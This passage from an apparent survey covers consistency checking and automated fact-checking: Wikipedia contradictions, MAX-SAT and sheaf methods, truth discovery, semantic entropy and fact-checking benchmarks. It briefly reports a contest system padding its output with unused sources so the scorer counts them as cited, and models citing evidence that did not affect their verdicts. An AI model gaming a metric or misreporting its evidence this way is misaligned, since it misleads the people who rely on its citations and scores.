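The 61.4% figure overstates how often the two projects contradict each other, because some mismatched answers are compatible. Examples are a film's year in one and its full release date in the other, or a long cast list and a single star. Even the last row mixes real conflicts with mistakes in the queries. One question was who ran fastest in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics. Wikidata does not distinguish the semi-finals, and the query returned Usain Bolt, who won the final. The share of mismatches also fell from 68.4% with the smallest model to 61.4% with the largest, which suggests that bad queries cause many of them.

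A person checked 80 of the system's labels and agreed with all of them. The check covered only whether each label described the two answers correctly, not whether the query was the right one. Some apparent conflicts may also not be real contradictions. For example, Wikipedia listed Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and Wikidata listed it as 10, possibly because the measurements come from different parts of the city.

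### Editors and a newer model

In October 2025, Tilman Bayer, the editor who reviewed the CLAIRE paper, began asking a newer model, GPT-5, to find at least one error in each day's featured article on Wikipedia's main page. Featured articles have the highest quality rating that editors give. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found at least one error that Bayer accepted as valid in 28 of 31 articles. This result can't be compared with WikiCollide scores, because GPT-5 could consult the whole web and Bayer was the only judge. Other editors also objected that the articles were not a representative sample.

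Some of the errors were contradictions within a single article. The infobox for the skyscraper 70 Pine Street gave it 70 floors, while the text gave it 67. An apparent act of vandalism in 2020 had changed the infobox, and nobody had noticed for five years. The introduction to the Gunpowder Plot article referred to the Sheriff of Worcester, while the body correctly referred to the Sheriff of Worcestershire. The mistake in the introduction had apparently lasted almost 16 years.

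Other cases had to be checked against a different reference. The article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had ranked him second among its sexiest men of 2014. The news report it cited supported this but was probably wrong, because *People* appears not to have numbered its list.

Editors who commented on the experiment made a similar distinction. One editor, Hog Farm, saw "strong potential for checking the internal consistency of the article" but did not trust the model for other checks. It had wrongly reported an error about a Missouri politician, and the evidence that contradicted its report was in a printed book. Another editor, SchroCat, thought such tools were useful for finding places where an introduction or infobox disagrees with the body, but poor at deciding how much weight a source deserves.

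Corrections can go wrong too. One sentence stated that two British coins of the same size "could not co-exist". GPT-5 flagged it because both coins had circulated for ten years, and Bayer reworded it. The editor Wehwalt replied that the original had fairly paraphrased the source and that the new wording added a doubt not found in the source.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has an open project to help volunteers find such problems. Its Phabricator page, *Make volunteers aware of inconsistencies/discrepancies present within Wikipedia*, lists three kinds of comparison: an article with other articles, with the sources it cites, and with the web. These correspond to the three references of corpus, supplied document and outside knowledge. CLAIRE only compares articles with other articles. A related site, Stanford's *Help Improve Wikipedia*, asks volunteers to review conflicts flagged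 by a program, and its team then submits the corrections. Its stated goal is to fix 100 inconsistencies.

In the discussion of Bayer's experiment, an editor called Andrew tried another model, Gemini, on that day's featured article, about the German battleship *Pommern*. Gemini flagged that the infobox listed 20 light guns and the text 22, and gave 22 as the generally accepted figure. Andrew found in the article's history that both places had originally said 20, until the main author changed the text in 2022 and forgot the infobox. Andrew wrote that he was not sure which number was correct. If 22 is right, the article was wrong in both places before 2022, and the contradiction appeared only when the author corrected one of them.

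## A proposal to fight misinformation by testing consistency alone

Finding out how many light guns the *Pommern* carried would take a naval reference work, but Gemini found the mismatch using only the article. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) propose using this easier kind of check against misinformation. They start from Brandolini's law, an adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times the effort of producing it. A program that found contradictions among laws, speeches or posts might reduce the effort of refuting them, because nobody would have to look up each claim.

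The proposal has two parts. A language model rates how well small sets of claims fit together, and a mathematical method combines the ratings to judge a whole network of claims. The paper tests only the rating and outlines the rest.

### Rating pairs of claims

Huntsman and colleagues gave each pair of claims to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, 100 times each. The model had to explain how the two claims were logically related, then rate their consistency from 0 to 10. The instructions told it to ignore whether either claim was true. Unrelated claims should get 10, as should two false claims that are compatible.

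The researchers found most of the ratings reasonable, and a second run gave almost the same results. They report no human ratings for comparison, so the experiment gives no accuracy figure, and both models are long out of date.

ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave a 0 to the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat", on the grounds that science supports evolution and refutes a flat Earth. The two claims are logically unrelated, since living things could evolve on a flat planet. The model had checked them against outside knowledge instead of against each other. The instructions may have contributed to this mistake, because they tell the model to ignore truth but also to give a 0 to a pair with one true and one false claim. ChatGPT 4 did not make this mistake in the answers that the researchers checked.

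A follow-up, *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025), tested the rating step against known answers. Nine models judged which pairs were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated in 76 sets of 5 to 23 artificial statements. The best models had an F1 of about 0.9 when few of the pairs were related, but no more than about 0.7 when most were. Newer models would probably do better, but the statements had a fixed grammar and none of the ambiguity of real posts.

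### Three claims that conflict only together

Some contradictions do not show up in any pair. Huntsman and colleagues use these three claims:

- The Earth is flat.
- The Earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

Any two of the three claims can be true together. The Earth can be flat and have a blue sky if not all flat planets have red skies. If the Earth is round, its sky can be blue even if all flat planets have red skies. If the Earth is flat and its sky is red, the first and third claims can both be true. But all three can't be true together, because the Earth's sky would have to be both red and blue.

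When the researchers had ChatGPT rate the three pairs, it sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair about flat planets and a flat Earth. In one answer, ChatGPT 4 rated it 5 and called it "a possible but not certain logical chain". The researchers conclude that the hidden contradiction is detectable. This conclusion is too generous, because the two claims are fully compatible and should have been rated 10. A perfect rater would give all three pairs 10 and miss the contradiction. To find it reliably, a program has to consider all three claims at once, as with the three rules about badges. Huntsman and Thomas later suggested also rating triples and larger groups, up to whatever size is practical.

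### From ratings to a formula

To judge a whole network, Huntsman and colleagues turn to propositional logic, in which each claim is a variable that is either true or false. Their example has four variables and four clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

(w ∨ ¬x) ∧ (w ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)

Each clause is a constraint, and a solution has to satisfy all four. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign true or false to the variables, but most of them fail:

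1. Suppose w is false. The first clause then requires x to be false and the second requires y to be true, which breaks the third. So w must be true, which satisfies the first two clauses.
2. If x is also true, the last two clauses hold whatever y and z are. This gives four solutions.
3. If x is false, the third clause requires y to be false, and the fourth then requires z to be false. This gives one more.

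| w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | True | True | False |
| True | True | False | True |
| True | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False |

A network of claims is globally consistent if its formula has at least one solution, which means the claims could all be true together. A consistent network can still contain false claims.

The flat-Earth claims have no solution. Let f be "the Earth is flat" and b be "the Earth has a blue sky". Since a red sky isn't blue, the claim about flat planets implies that the Earth is not flat or its sky is not blue, so the formula is f ∧ b ∧ (¬f ∨ ¬b).

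Real collections of claims usually contain contradictions too, so Huntsman and colleagues use maximum satisfiability, or MAX-SAT, which doesn't require every clause to be satisfied. Each clause gets a weight, and the program looks for the assignment that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied clauses. The table compares equal weights of 1 with a version that gives the claim that the sky is blue a weight of 5, because anyone can observe it.

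| Earth is flat | Sky is blue | Clause broken | Total, equal weights | Total, blue sky weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Flat planets have red skies | 2 | 6 |
| True | False | The sky is blue | 2 | 2 |
| False | True | The Earth is flat | 2 | 6 |
| False | False | Both claims about the Earth | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, three assignments tie for the best score. The extra weight rules out one of them, but it doesn't determine whether to reject the claim that the Earth is flat or the claim that flat planets have red skies. Larger networks are also hard to solve exactly, since thirty claims allow about a billion assignments and no known method solves every large MAX-SAT problem quickly, although good approximations exist.

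Huntsman and colleagues describe all this using sheaves. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that describes when local pieces of information match where they overlap and so fit together into a whole. Here the pieces are truth values for small groups of claims, and the whole is a solution of the formula. A number called the consistency radius measures how inconsistent the pieces are. A small radius may be due to noise, while a large one means that no adjustment will reconcile them. Applying this to text is still mostly a plan. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) lists using sheaves to find inconsistencies between documents as a future direction, and *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* (2026) uses the consistency radius to measure how well a scientific model fits observations.

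### How many statements must be false

Every contradiction contains at least one false statement, so the number of false statements in a network is at least the size of the smallest set that includes at least one statement from each contradiction.

Suppose the refrigerator that stores Ardolan failed one night, and four members of staff say when:

| Person | Time of the failure |
|---|---|
| Ana | Between 1 and 3 a.m. |
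| Ben | Between 2 and 5 a.m. |
| Cleo | Between 4 and 7 a.m. |
| Dev | Between 6 and 8 a.m. |

Ana contradicts Cleo and Dev, and Ben contradicts Dev. No single person is involved in all three contradictions, so at least two of the four are wrong. But there are three ways for exactly two to be wrong:

- The failure was between 2 and 3, so Cleo and Dev are wrong.
- It was between 4 and 5, so Ana and Dev are wrong.
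- It was between 6 and 7, so Ana and Ben are wrong.

Everyone is right in at least one of these cases and wrong in at least one other. More than two of them could also be wrong. If the refrigerator failed at 1.30, only Ana is right, and if it failed at midnight, nobody is.

Let xᵢ be 1 if statement i is false and 0 if it is true. The minimum number of false statements is the smallest Σxᵢ such that the xᵢ in each contradiction add up to at least 1. For the three flat-Earth claims, the minimum is 1, because rejecting any one of them removes the conflict. If k statements give k different birth years for the same person, at least k − 1 are false.

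This minimum can be far from the number of statements involved in contradictions. If one statement gives a date that conflicts with the date in 30 others, all 31 are contradicted, but only one is false if the 30 are correct. If the single statement is correct, 30 are false.

### Estimating which sources to trust

In the example of the 31 dates, most people would side with the 30. A field called truth discovery tries to make such choices systematically. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that its methods combine conflicting data from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is. The reasoning is deliberately circular: sources are reliable if they give correct facts, and facts are probably correct if reliable sources give them. A program starts with a guess and repeatedly updates both estimates until they stop changing. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin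 Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu presented in 2007, did this for websites.

*Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015), applies the idea to 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web. It estimates the accuracy of 119 million pages from the facts they contain instead of the links that point to them, because gossip sites attract many links without being reliable.

The simpler model that the proposal builds on shows how the calculation works. Suppose the leaflet gives Ardolan's maximum dose as 60 mg, while a drug handbook and a hospital website give 40 mg. All three give the same maximum storage temperature.

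1. Start by assuming that each source is right 80% of the time. If there are four possible wrong values, a source gives any particular one 5% of the time.
2. If the true maximum is 40 mg, the probability of these three answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.032. If it is 60 mg, the probability is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002. For each of the other three values it is 0.05³ = 0.000125.
3. Divide each number by their total, 0.034375. This gives 40 mg a probability of 93.1% and 60 mg a probability of 5.8%.
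4. The same calculation gives the storage temperature, on which all three agree, a probability of 99.9%.
5. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of its facts. The leaflet falls to (5.8 + 99.9)/2 = 52.9%, and the other two rise to 96.5%.

A second round with the new accuracies raises the probability of 40 mg to 99.9%.

Suppose two more websites have copied the leaflet, so 60 mg appears in three sources and 40 mg in two. The first round gives 60 mg a probability of 94.1%. The handbook and the hospital website fall to 52.9%, and the leaflet and its copies rise to 97.0%. After the second round, the program gives the misprinted 60 mg a probability of more than 99.99%.

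The model fails because it multiplies the probabilities as if each source had found its answer independently. Shared mistakes can reveal copying because, under the assumptions above, two independent sources would give the same wrong value only 4 × 0.05² = 1% of the time, but the same right value 64% of the time. But a program can use this clue only if it already knows some of the right values. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Berti-Equille and Waguih, 2014) cites several 2009 and 2010 papers on copying, yet in 2015 Dong and colleagues still described detecting it among billions of web sources as an open problem.

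The programs that extract facts from the pages also make errors. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 votes for each country. The full Knowledge-Based Trust model therefore estimates the programs' reliability separately from the pages' reliability. It can also take its starting accuracies from an existing database instead of assuming 80% for every source, which brings in outside knowledge at the first step.

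### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Researchers use the same kind of agreement to check language models. Facts a model has learned should stay the same each time it answers, whereas details it makes up should vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested this in *SelfCheckGPT* with 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. They used GPT-3 to generate 20 more versions of each passage, then scored every sentence by how often the other versions contradicted or failed to support it. People had labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly wrong.

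The team also checked the same passages against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so the experiment directly compares internal consistency with outside evidence. The figures are correlations between each method's passage-level scores and the human annotators' scores.

| Method of comparison | With 20 repeated answers | With the Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 0.61 | 0.57 |
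| NLI model | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Comparing repeated answers worked surprisingly well for an approach that uses no outside evidence. But the two stronger methods both improved when they had a real source, though it was only a paragraph long. A later method, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), compares individual facts instead of sentences, so it can show which part of a sentence is suspect.

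Semantic entropy measures disagreement by meaning instead of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that entail each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula, in which pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

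H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times for Ardolan's maximum dose. If it says 40 mg six times, 60 mg three times and 50 mg once, the entropy is 0.90. The entropy is highest, at ln 10 = 2.30, when all ten answers differ. If the model says 60 mg every time, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model said 40 mg every time.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for a version that ignores meaning. It can raise false alarms. For example, it counted answers as disagreeing when some dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers an estimate that takes less.

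Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way each time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent if 15 extra samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 36% to 54% on these errors, compared with 82% to 92% on other errors. A score near or below 50% follows almost directly from the definition, because these answers never vary in meaning and correct answers cannot vary less. It is more informative that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did, and that methods that do not rely on repeated answers were also worse at detecting them.

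A second model helps detect self-consistent errors, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Adding signals from a second model to a trained error detector improved its AUROC on self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 1.5 to 10 points. The second model serves as an outside source, but it may have learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages.

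A model can also make its errors more consistent as it writes, because each new sentence depends on the ones before it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run of them. The follow-on errors were nearly four times as common, so semantic entropy gave the weakest warning for most of the errors.

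### Coherent falsehoods

The main objection to testing consistency alone is that false statements can be consistent with each other. This happens when someone lies carefully or copies a mistake faithfully.

Huntsman and Thomas's own illustration happens to contain an example. They represent claims as a graph and give each related pair a positive weight if the claims are consistent and a negative weight if they conflict. A program then divides the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. The score for a division, called its coherence, is minus the sum of the weights of the pairs it separates, so separating conflicting claims raises it. Among nine statements about Dutch cities, one of the best-scoring divisions accepts these three:

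- The Hague is the capital.
- Parliament is in The Hague.
- The prime minister lives in The Hague.

The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. A group of statements that includes this fact scores slightly lower than one with the wrong capital, because the true statements place parliament outside the capital and so fit together less neatly.

Another top-scoring division accepts both The Hague and Nijmegen as the capital. The statements name three different capitals, so there are three conflicting pairs, and a division into two groups can separate at most two of them. The score is the same whether the program accepts one capital or two. A MAX-SAT formula can prevent the program from accepting two by making "not both" a clause that no solution may break.

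Coordinated campaigns have exploited agreement between sources. In 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper, published an anonymous letter claiming that the US military had created the AIDS virus. In 1985 a Soviet weekly repeated the story and cited the *Patriot*. The historian Thomas Boghardt has traced the campaign to the KGB, so the two apparent sources were one. In 2020 the research group EU DisinfoLab described a network of more than 750 fake news outlets in over 100 countries that promoted Indian interests. A program that counted sources or looked for contradictions would have found plenty of support for the outlets' claims.

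Other campaigns contradict themselves, and a program like the one Huntsman and colleagues propose might catch those. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and media blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet, and later a Ukrainian missile. The two stories conflict, so at least one had to be false. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the missile had come from territory held by pro-Russian separatists, so both stories were false.

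Training a language model on many texts does not reliably filter out coherent errors. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59.0%. When every error of a type followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. One false rule was an exception, with 55.6% for the correct solution. The models were also tiny by current standards.

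### Coherence, correspondence and anchors

Philosophers have long debated what makes a statement true. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts, so "the refrigerator failed at 4.30" is true if it failed at 4.30. On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a suitable system of other statements. Huntsman and colleagues write that their proposal could be a first step towards implementing a coherence theory with algorithms.

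Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth because false statements can also fit into a coherent system. He used the example of Bishop Stubbs, who died of natural causes, though someone could invent a coherent history in which he was hanged for murder. Defenders reply that only certain systems count, such as what people actually believe or what they would believe after a full investigation. A program for finding misinformation can work without settling this dispute because it needs only the weaker idea that incoherence is a sign of error, which someone who holds the correspondence theory can also accept.

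Huntsman and colleagues answer the objection about coherent falsehoods by adding established facts as anchors. In a MAX-SAT problem, an anchor is a clause with a very large weight. If a temperature log shows that the refrigerator failed at 4.30, then Ana and Dev are wrong, and all three contradictions are resolved. One outside fact is enough to judge four statements, so a map of contradictions can save work by showing which fact is worth looking up.

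But an anchor is a trusted reference, like the sources behind COVID-Fact, and somebody has to choose it. It also affects only claims connected to it. In 1983 few readers knew of any established fact that contradicted the letter in the *Patriot*.

Another problem appears in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, where Huntsman (2025) used language models to extract claims from the argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office in February 2025. The program divided six claims about ending the war in Ukraine into two groups of three, but the score was the same whichever group was accepted. Huntsman broke the tie with a claim he considered established, that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and repeatedly broken agreements. That meant also accepting the rest of its group, including the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees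 would be "meaningless". This is a policy judgement that fits the established claim but does not follow from it, since someone could accept the history and still favour a ceasefire.

Huntsman and colleagues do not make truth the main test, partly because they doubt that a language model could ever be a trustworthy arbiter of it. A model's answers reflect the "received wisdom" in its training data. They also argue that people's trust often has little to do with facts, and that in a liberal democracy, a system that ruled on truth would conflict with widely held, legally protected beliefs. A consistency checker avoids some of these problems because it can show that two of a speaker's statements conflict without determining which to give up.

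A consistency test still needs some knowledge of the world to recognise a conflict, if only that a red sky isn't blue, and people may dispute that knowledge too. The paper expresses the modest hope that citizens will get reliable tools for finding "where their basic disagreements actually lie". For the staff who disagree about the refrigerator, such a tool would identify the three pairs of conflicting accounts, but the staff would still have to find the temperature log themselves.

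## Fact-checking new claims on the open web

The records that could settle many public claims are on the web, where a program can search for them. Programs tested on FEVER had to search only Wikipedia, where its claims came from. On the open web, nobody knows in advance whether the evidence exists, and the pages a program finds may be wrong, out of date or copied from one another.

### From a claim to a verdict

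CheckThat!, a yearly contest for fact-checking programs, divides the work into steps, which Truong and Tian (2026) list in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*:

1. Pick out claims that are worth checking.
2. Find out whether someone has already checked the same claim.
3. Gather evidence.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict.
5. Explain the verdict. In 2026 the contest added a further task, writing the full article that a fact-checker would publish.

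Most benchmarks test only the third and fourth steps. One of the most widely used is AVeriTeC, which has 4,568 claims that 50 professional fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim comes with a set of questions, answers to them from web pages, and a written justification of the verdict. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, give the labels of its 3,068 training claims:

| Label | Claims | Share |
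|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 1,743 | 56.8% |
| Supported | 847 | 27.6% |
| Not enough information | 282 | 9.2% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 196 | 6.4% |

FEVER has no equivalent of the last label. Wang and colleagues use it when credible, relevant evidence both supports and contradicts a claim and nothing resolves the conflict. A claim with too little evidence gets "not enough information". Separate labels let readers know whether to look for more evidence or weigh the conflicting evidence already found.

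The label's second half, cherry-picking, covers selective claims, such as a politician quoting the one good month in a bad year. The sources may all agree on every month's figure, but an annotator has to give the claim the same label as one on which two sources contradict each other.

### Nine systems on four datasets

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. SciFact has scientific claims written by experts, ClimateCheck has social-media posts to check against 394,269 scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims to check against Wikipedia. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the systems. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY came first and second in AVeriTeC's 2025 contest, which limited entrants to small, openly available models and a minute per claim.

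| System | Sees evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | No | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, trained on each dataset | No | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | No | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) with keyword search | Yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
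| AIC CTU | Yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY leads on three datasets but does far worse on ClimateCheck than a classifier that only counts the words in a claim. That classifier had trained on ClimateCheck's own posts and could learn which words go with which label, whereas SANCTUARY had to match slang and hashtags to the formal language of scientific abstracts. A team that tested only on SciFact would have chosen the wrong system for climate posts on social media.

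All the systems tested on AVeriTeC were poor at recognising conflicting evidence. The best F1 for that label was 0.22, and two of the systems that used evidence scored 0.

The team also gave two Llama models the gold evidence instead of pages found by keyword search. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That fits AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, but their results on ClimateCheck and SciFact suggest that the step from evidence to verdict also needs improvement. On ClimateCheck, the larger Llama model was right 53.9% of the time with no evidence and 34.5% with retrieved evidence. Adding the reported 15 points for gold evidence brings it to about 50%, still below its score with no evidence. On SciFact, SANCTUARY reached 70.2% with pages it had found itself, while the same Llama model would reach only about 65% with gold evidence.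 Both gold-evidence figures are approximate, because the team used slightly different keyword searches for the two sets of results.

Some of the systems' apparent mistakes are probably labelling errors. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of these mistakes, and both judged that 38% were labelling errors or debatable cases. The sample is small, and two models from one company may make similar errors, but the team's advice to ignore gaps of less than five points seems sensible.

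### Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the team also ran a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, though no longer among the strongest by late 2026. The model received the same instructions each time, and only the evidence changed.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% (51 right) | 69.1% (38 right) |
| Found by keyword search | 38.1% (24 right) | 60.0% (33 right) |
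| Keyword search, with a second round if the model asked for it | 47.6% (30 right) | 56.4% (31 right) |
| Gold | 87.3% (55 right) | 70.9% (39 right) |

The model with retrieved evidence did worse on AVeriTeC than always answering "refuted", which would be right for more than half of the claims in a typical sample.

The search was very weak. It ranked pages by the distinctive words they shared with the claim and returned three passages. In the study's main test, five results from this method covered only about 13% of the evidence annotators had recorded for AVeriTeC.

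A model may also be marked wrong for following its instructions. Under the team's Llama prompt, the model had to judge how the evidence relates to the claim and could answer "not enough information" if the evidence didn't settle it. If Opus received similar wording, "not enough information" was the right response to three irrelevant passages, but the benchmark would usually have counted it as wrong. The team doesn't report which wrong answers Opus gave. The drop from 81.0% to 38.1% therefore shows that bad evidence can be worse than none, but not how well Opus would do with a modern search engine.

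By contrast, search improved accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested another model, GPT-5.4, on 500 AVeriTeC claims. The model was right 53.4% of the time without search and 77.0% with OpenAI's search tool.

Models can miss good evidence when it is surrounded by irrelevant text. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed gold evidence at different depths in passages from Wikipedia's article on llamas. On claims from FEVEROUS, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% with no evidence, 82% with the gold evidence alone, and 52% with that evidence in the middle of about 16,000 tokens of filler. Evidence helped more near the start or end of the prompt, though a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was much less sensitive to its position.

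### How a model can be right without evidence

Opus got 51 of 63 AVeriTeC claims right from the claim alone, and adding the gold evidence raised that to only 55. There are at least three ways it could have gotten the 51 right without evidence.

A model that judges a claim without evidence may be relying on facts it learned in training. If it has learned when a law passed, for example, it can reject a claim with the wrong date. This is a legitimate use of parametric knowledge, but it gives the reader no source to check. Bernardelle and colleagues found that five open models, choosing between only two labels, could judge 72% to 83% of ClimateFEVER's claims with no evidence, and 53% to 64% of the claims in two Wikipedia-based datasets.

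AVeriTeC appeared in 2023 and takes its claims from published fact-checks, so if a model was trained later on large parts of the web, its training data probably includes many of the verdicts. A model that labels one of these claims correctly may be remembering the fact-check, which does not show how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

Opus may also have used the wording of the claims. Many labels in the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset could be predicted from style, and so can some in AVeriTeC, where a word-frequency classifier's macro-F1 is 14 points above random guessing. But the classifier scores only 37.1, far below the 69.0 that Opus reached without evidence, so simple word counts can't explain most of Opus's score.

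The experiment can't separate knowledge from memorised verdicts. Testing the model on claims made after its training ended is one way to separate them. Changing a detail in an old claim would also help, because a model that had only memorised the verdict would tend to repeat it.

### Taking the evidence away

A related problem is that a model may cite evidence that had no influence on its verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by removing what the model cites:

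1. Give the model a claim and a set of sentences, and have it return a verdict and the sentences it relied on.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

A model might cite the only sentence that supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. If that sentence is removed, the model should change its verdict to "not enough information". In the paper's example, the model keeps its verdict and cites an unrelated sentence instead.

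Let a₀ be the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ the accuracy after the first round, both measured against the original labels. The immediate sensitivity is 1 − a₁/a₀. If a model matches the original labels on 80% of claims before deletion and 60% after the first round, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. A model that relied entirely on the sentences it cited, with no other evidence available, would score 1.

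Deng and colleagues found that standard language models kept many of their verdicts through every round of evidence deletion, and concluded that the models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. This is the most likely explanation, but a model may also keep its verdict because another sentence supports the claim just as well, or because it cited the wrong sentence and the right one stayed in place. Deleting evidence over several rounds reduces the first problem more than the second.

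To fix this, the team trained on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the usual verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. They first used three other models to look for supporting sentences that the annotators had missed, so that training would not penalize correct answers. Models trained this way relied more on the evidence than models trained normally.

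Citations can also raise a score without affecting the verdict. Truong and Tian's entry for CheckThat! receives the human fact-checker's verdict and writes an article to match it. It then adds a closing sentence listing any sources it could not use, so that the contest's scoring counts them as cited. This helped raise its evidence coverage score to 0.902, against 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. Truong and Tian acknowledge that this step does not reflect real use of those sources.

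### Claims less than a day old

Fact-checkers mostly deal with recent claims, for which a model has no memorised verdict and the web may have little evidence. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built a system called RealTiCheck for this work:

1. A language model writes five questions about the claim, some of them meant to turn up evidence against it.
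2. The system takes the first ten search results for each question and splits the pages into passages.
3. A language model judges whether each passage supports the claim.
4. If a large enough share of the evidence supports the claim, the system answers "supported", and otherwise "not supported".

Its macro-F1 on older benchmark claims was 0.81. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%.

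The team then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims published within the previous 24 hours. When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. When it required 25%, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83.

Sprawdzam To's *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on a Polish fact-checking site, adds detail from the paper's tables. Two fact-checkers judged each of the 174 claims, and a third person decided the 47 (27%) on which they disagreed. On the other 127 claims, RealTiCheck's F1 was 0.87. The researchers' university reported that the system agreed with fact-checkers 87% of the time, but F1 is not a rate of agreement. Sprawdzam To could not establish how the university had calculated its figure.

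The same article reports that at one setting, RealTiCheck's "supported" answers matched the fact-checkers' verdicts 84% of the time, but about seven in ten of its "not supported" answers were wrong. However many answers of each kind it gave, between 70% and 84% of the claims must therefore have been supported in the fact-checkers' view. If a share p of the claims is supported, a program that always answers "supported" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is between 0.82 and 0.91 here. RealTiCheck's F1 of 0.83 is no better than this trivial program's, although its precision of 88% at the stricter setting is an improvement.

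The system did worst on unsupported claims, a minority that would include false rumours. A journalist could use RealTiCheck to find sources for a claim quickly, but should not treat "not supported" as a sign that the claim is false. Kumar explains in the university's announcement that the tool reports only whether sources contain evidence for a claim.

RealTiCheck's fact-checkers disagreed with each other far more often than Snopes and PolitiFact did. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) found only one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both sites had checked. Those verdicts came from finished articles, often written after days of research, about claims that both sites had chosen to cover. RealTiCheck's fact-checkers had to judge whatever claims the team gave them, using the evidence available that day. Part of the 27% disagreement probably reflects how little evidence there was,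 and no system could agree with both fact-checkers on those claims.

### Evidence that does not exist yet

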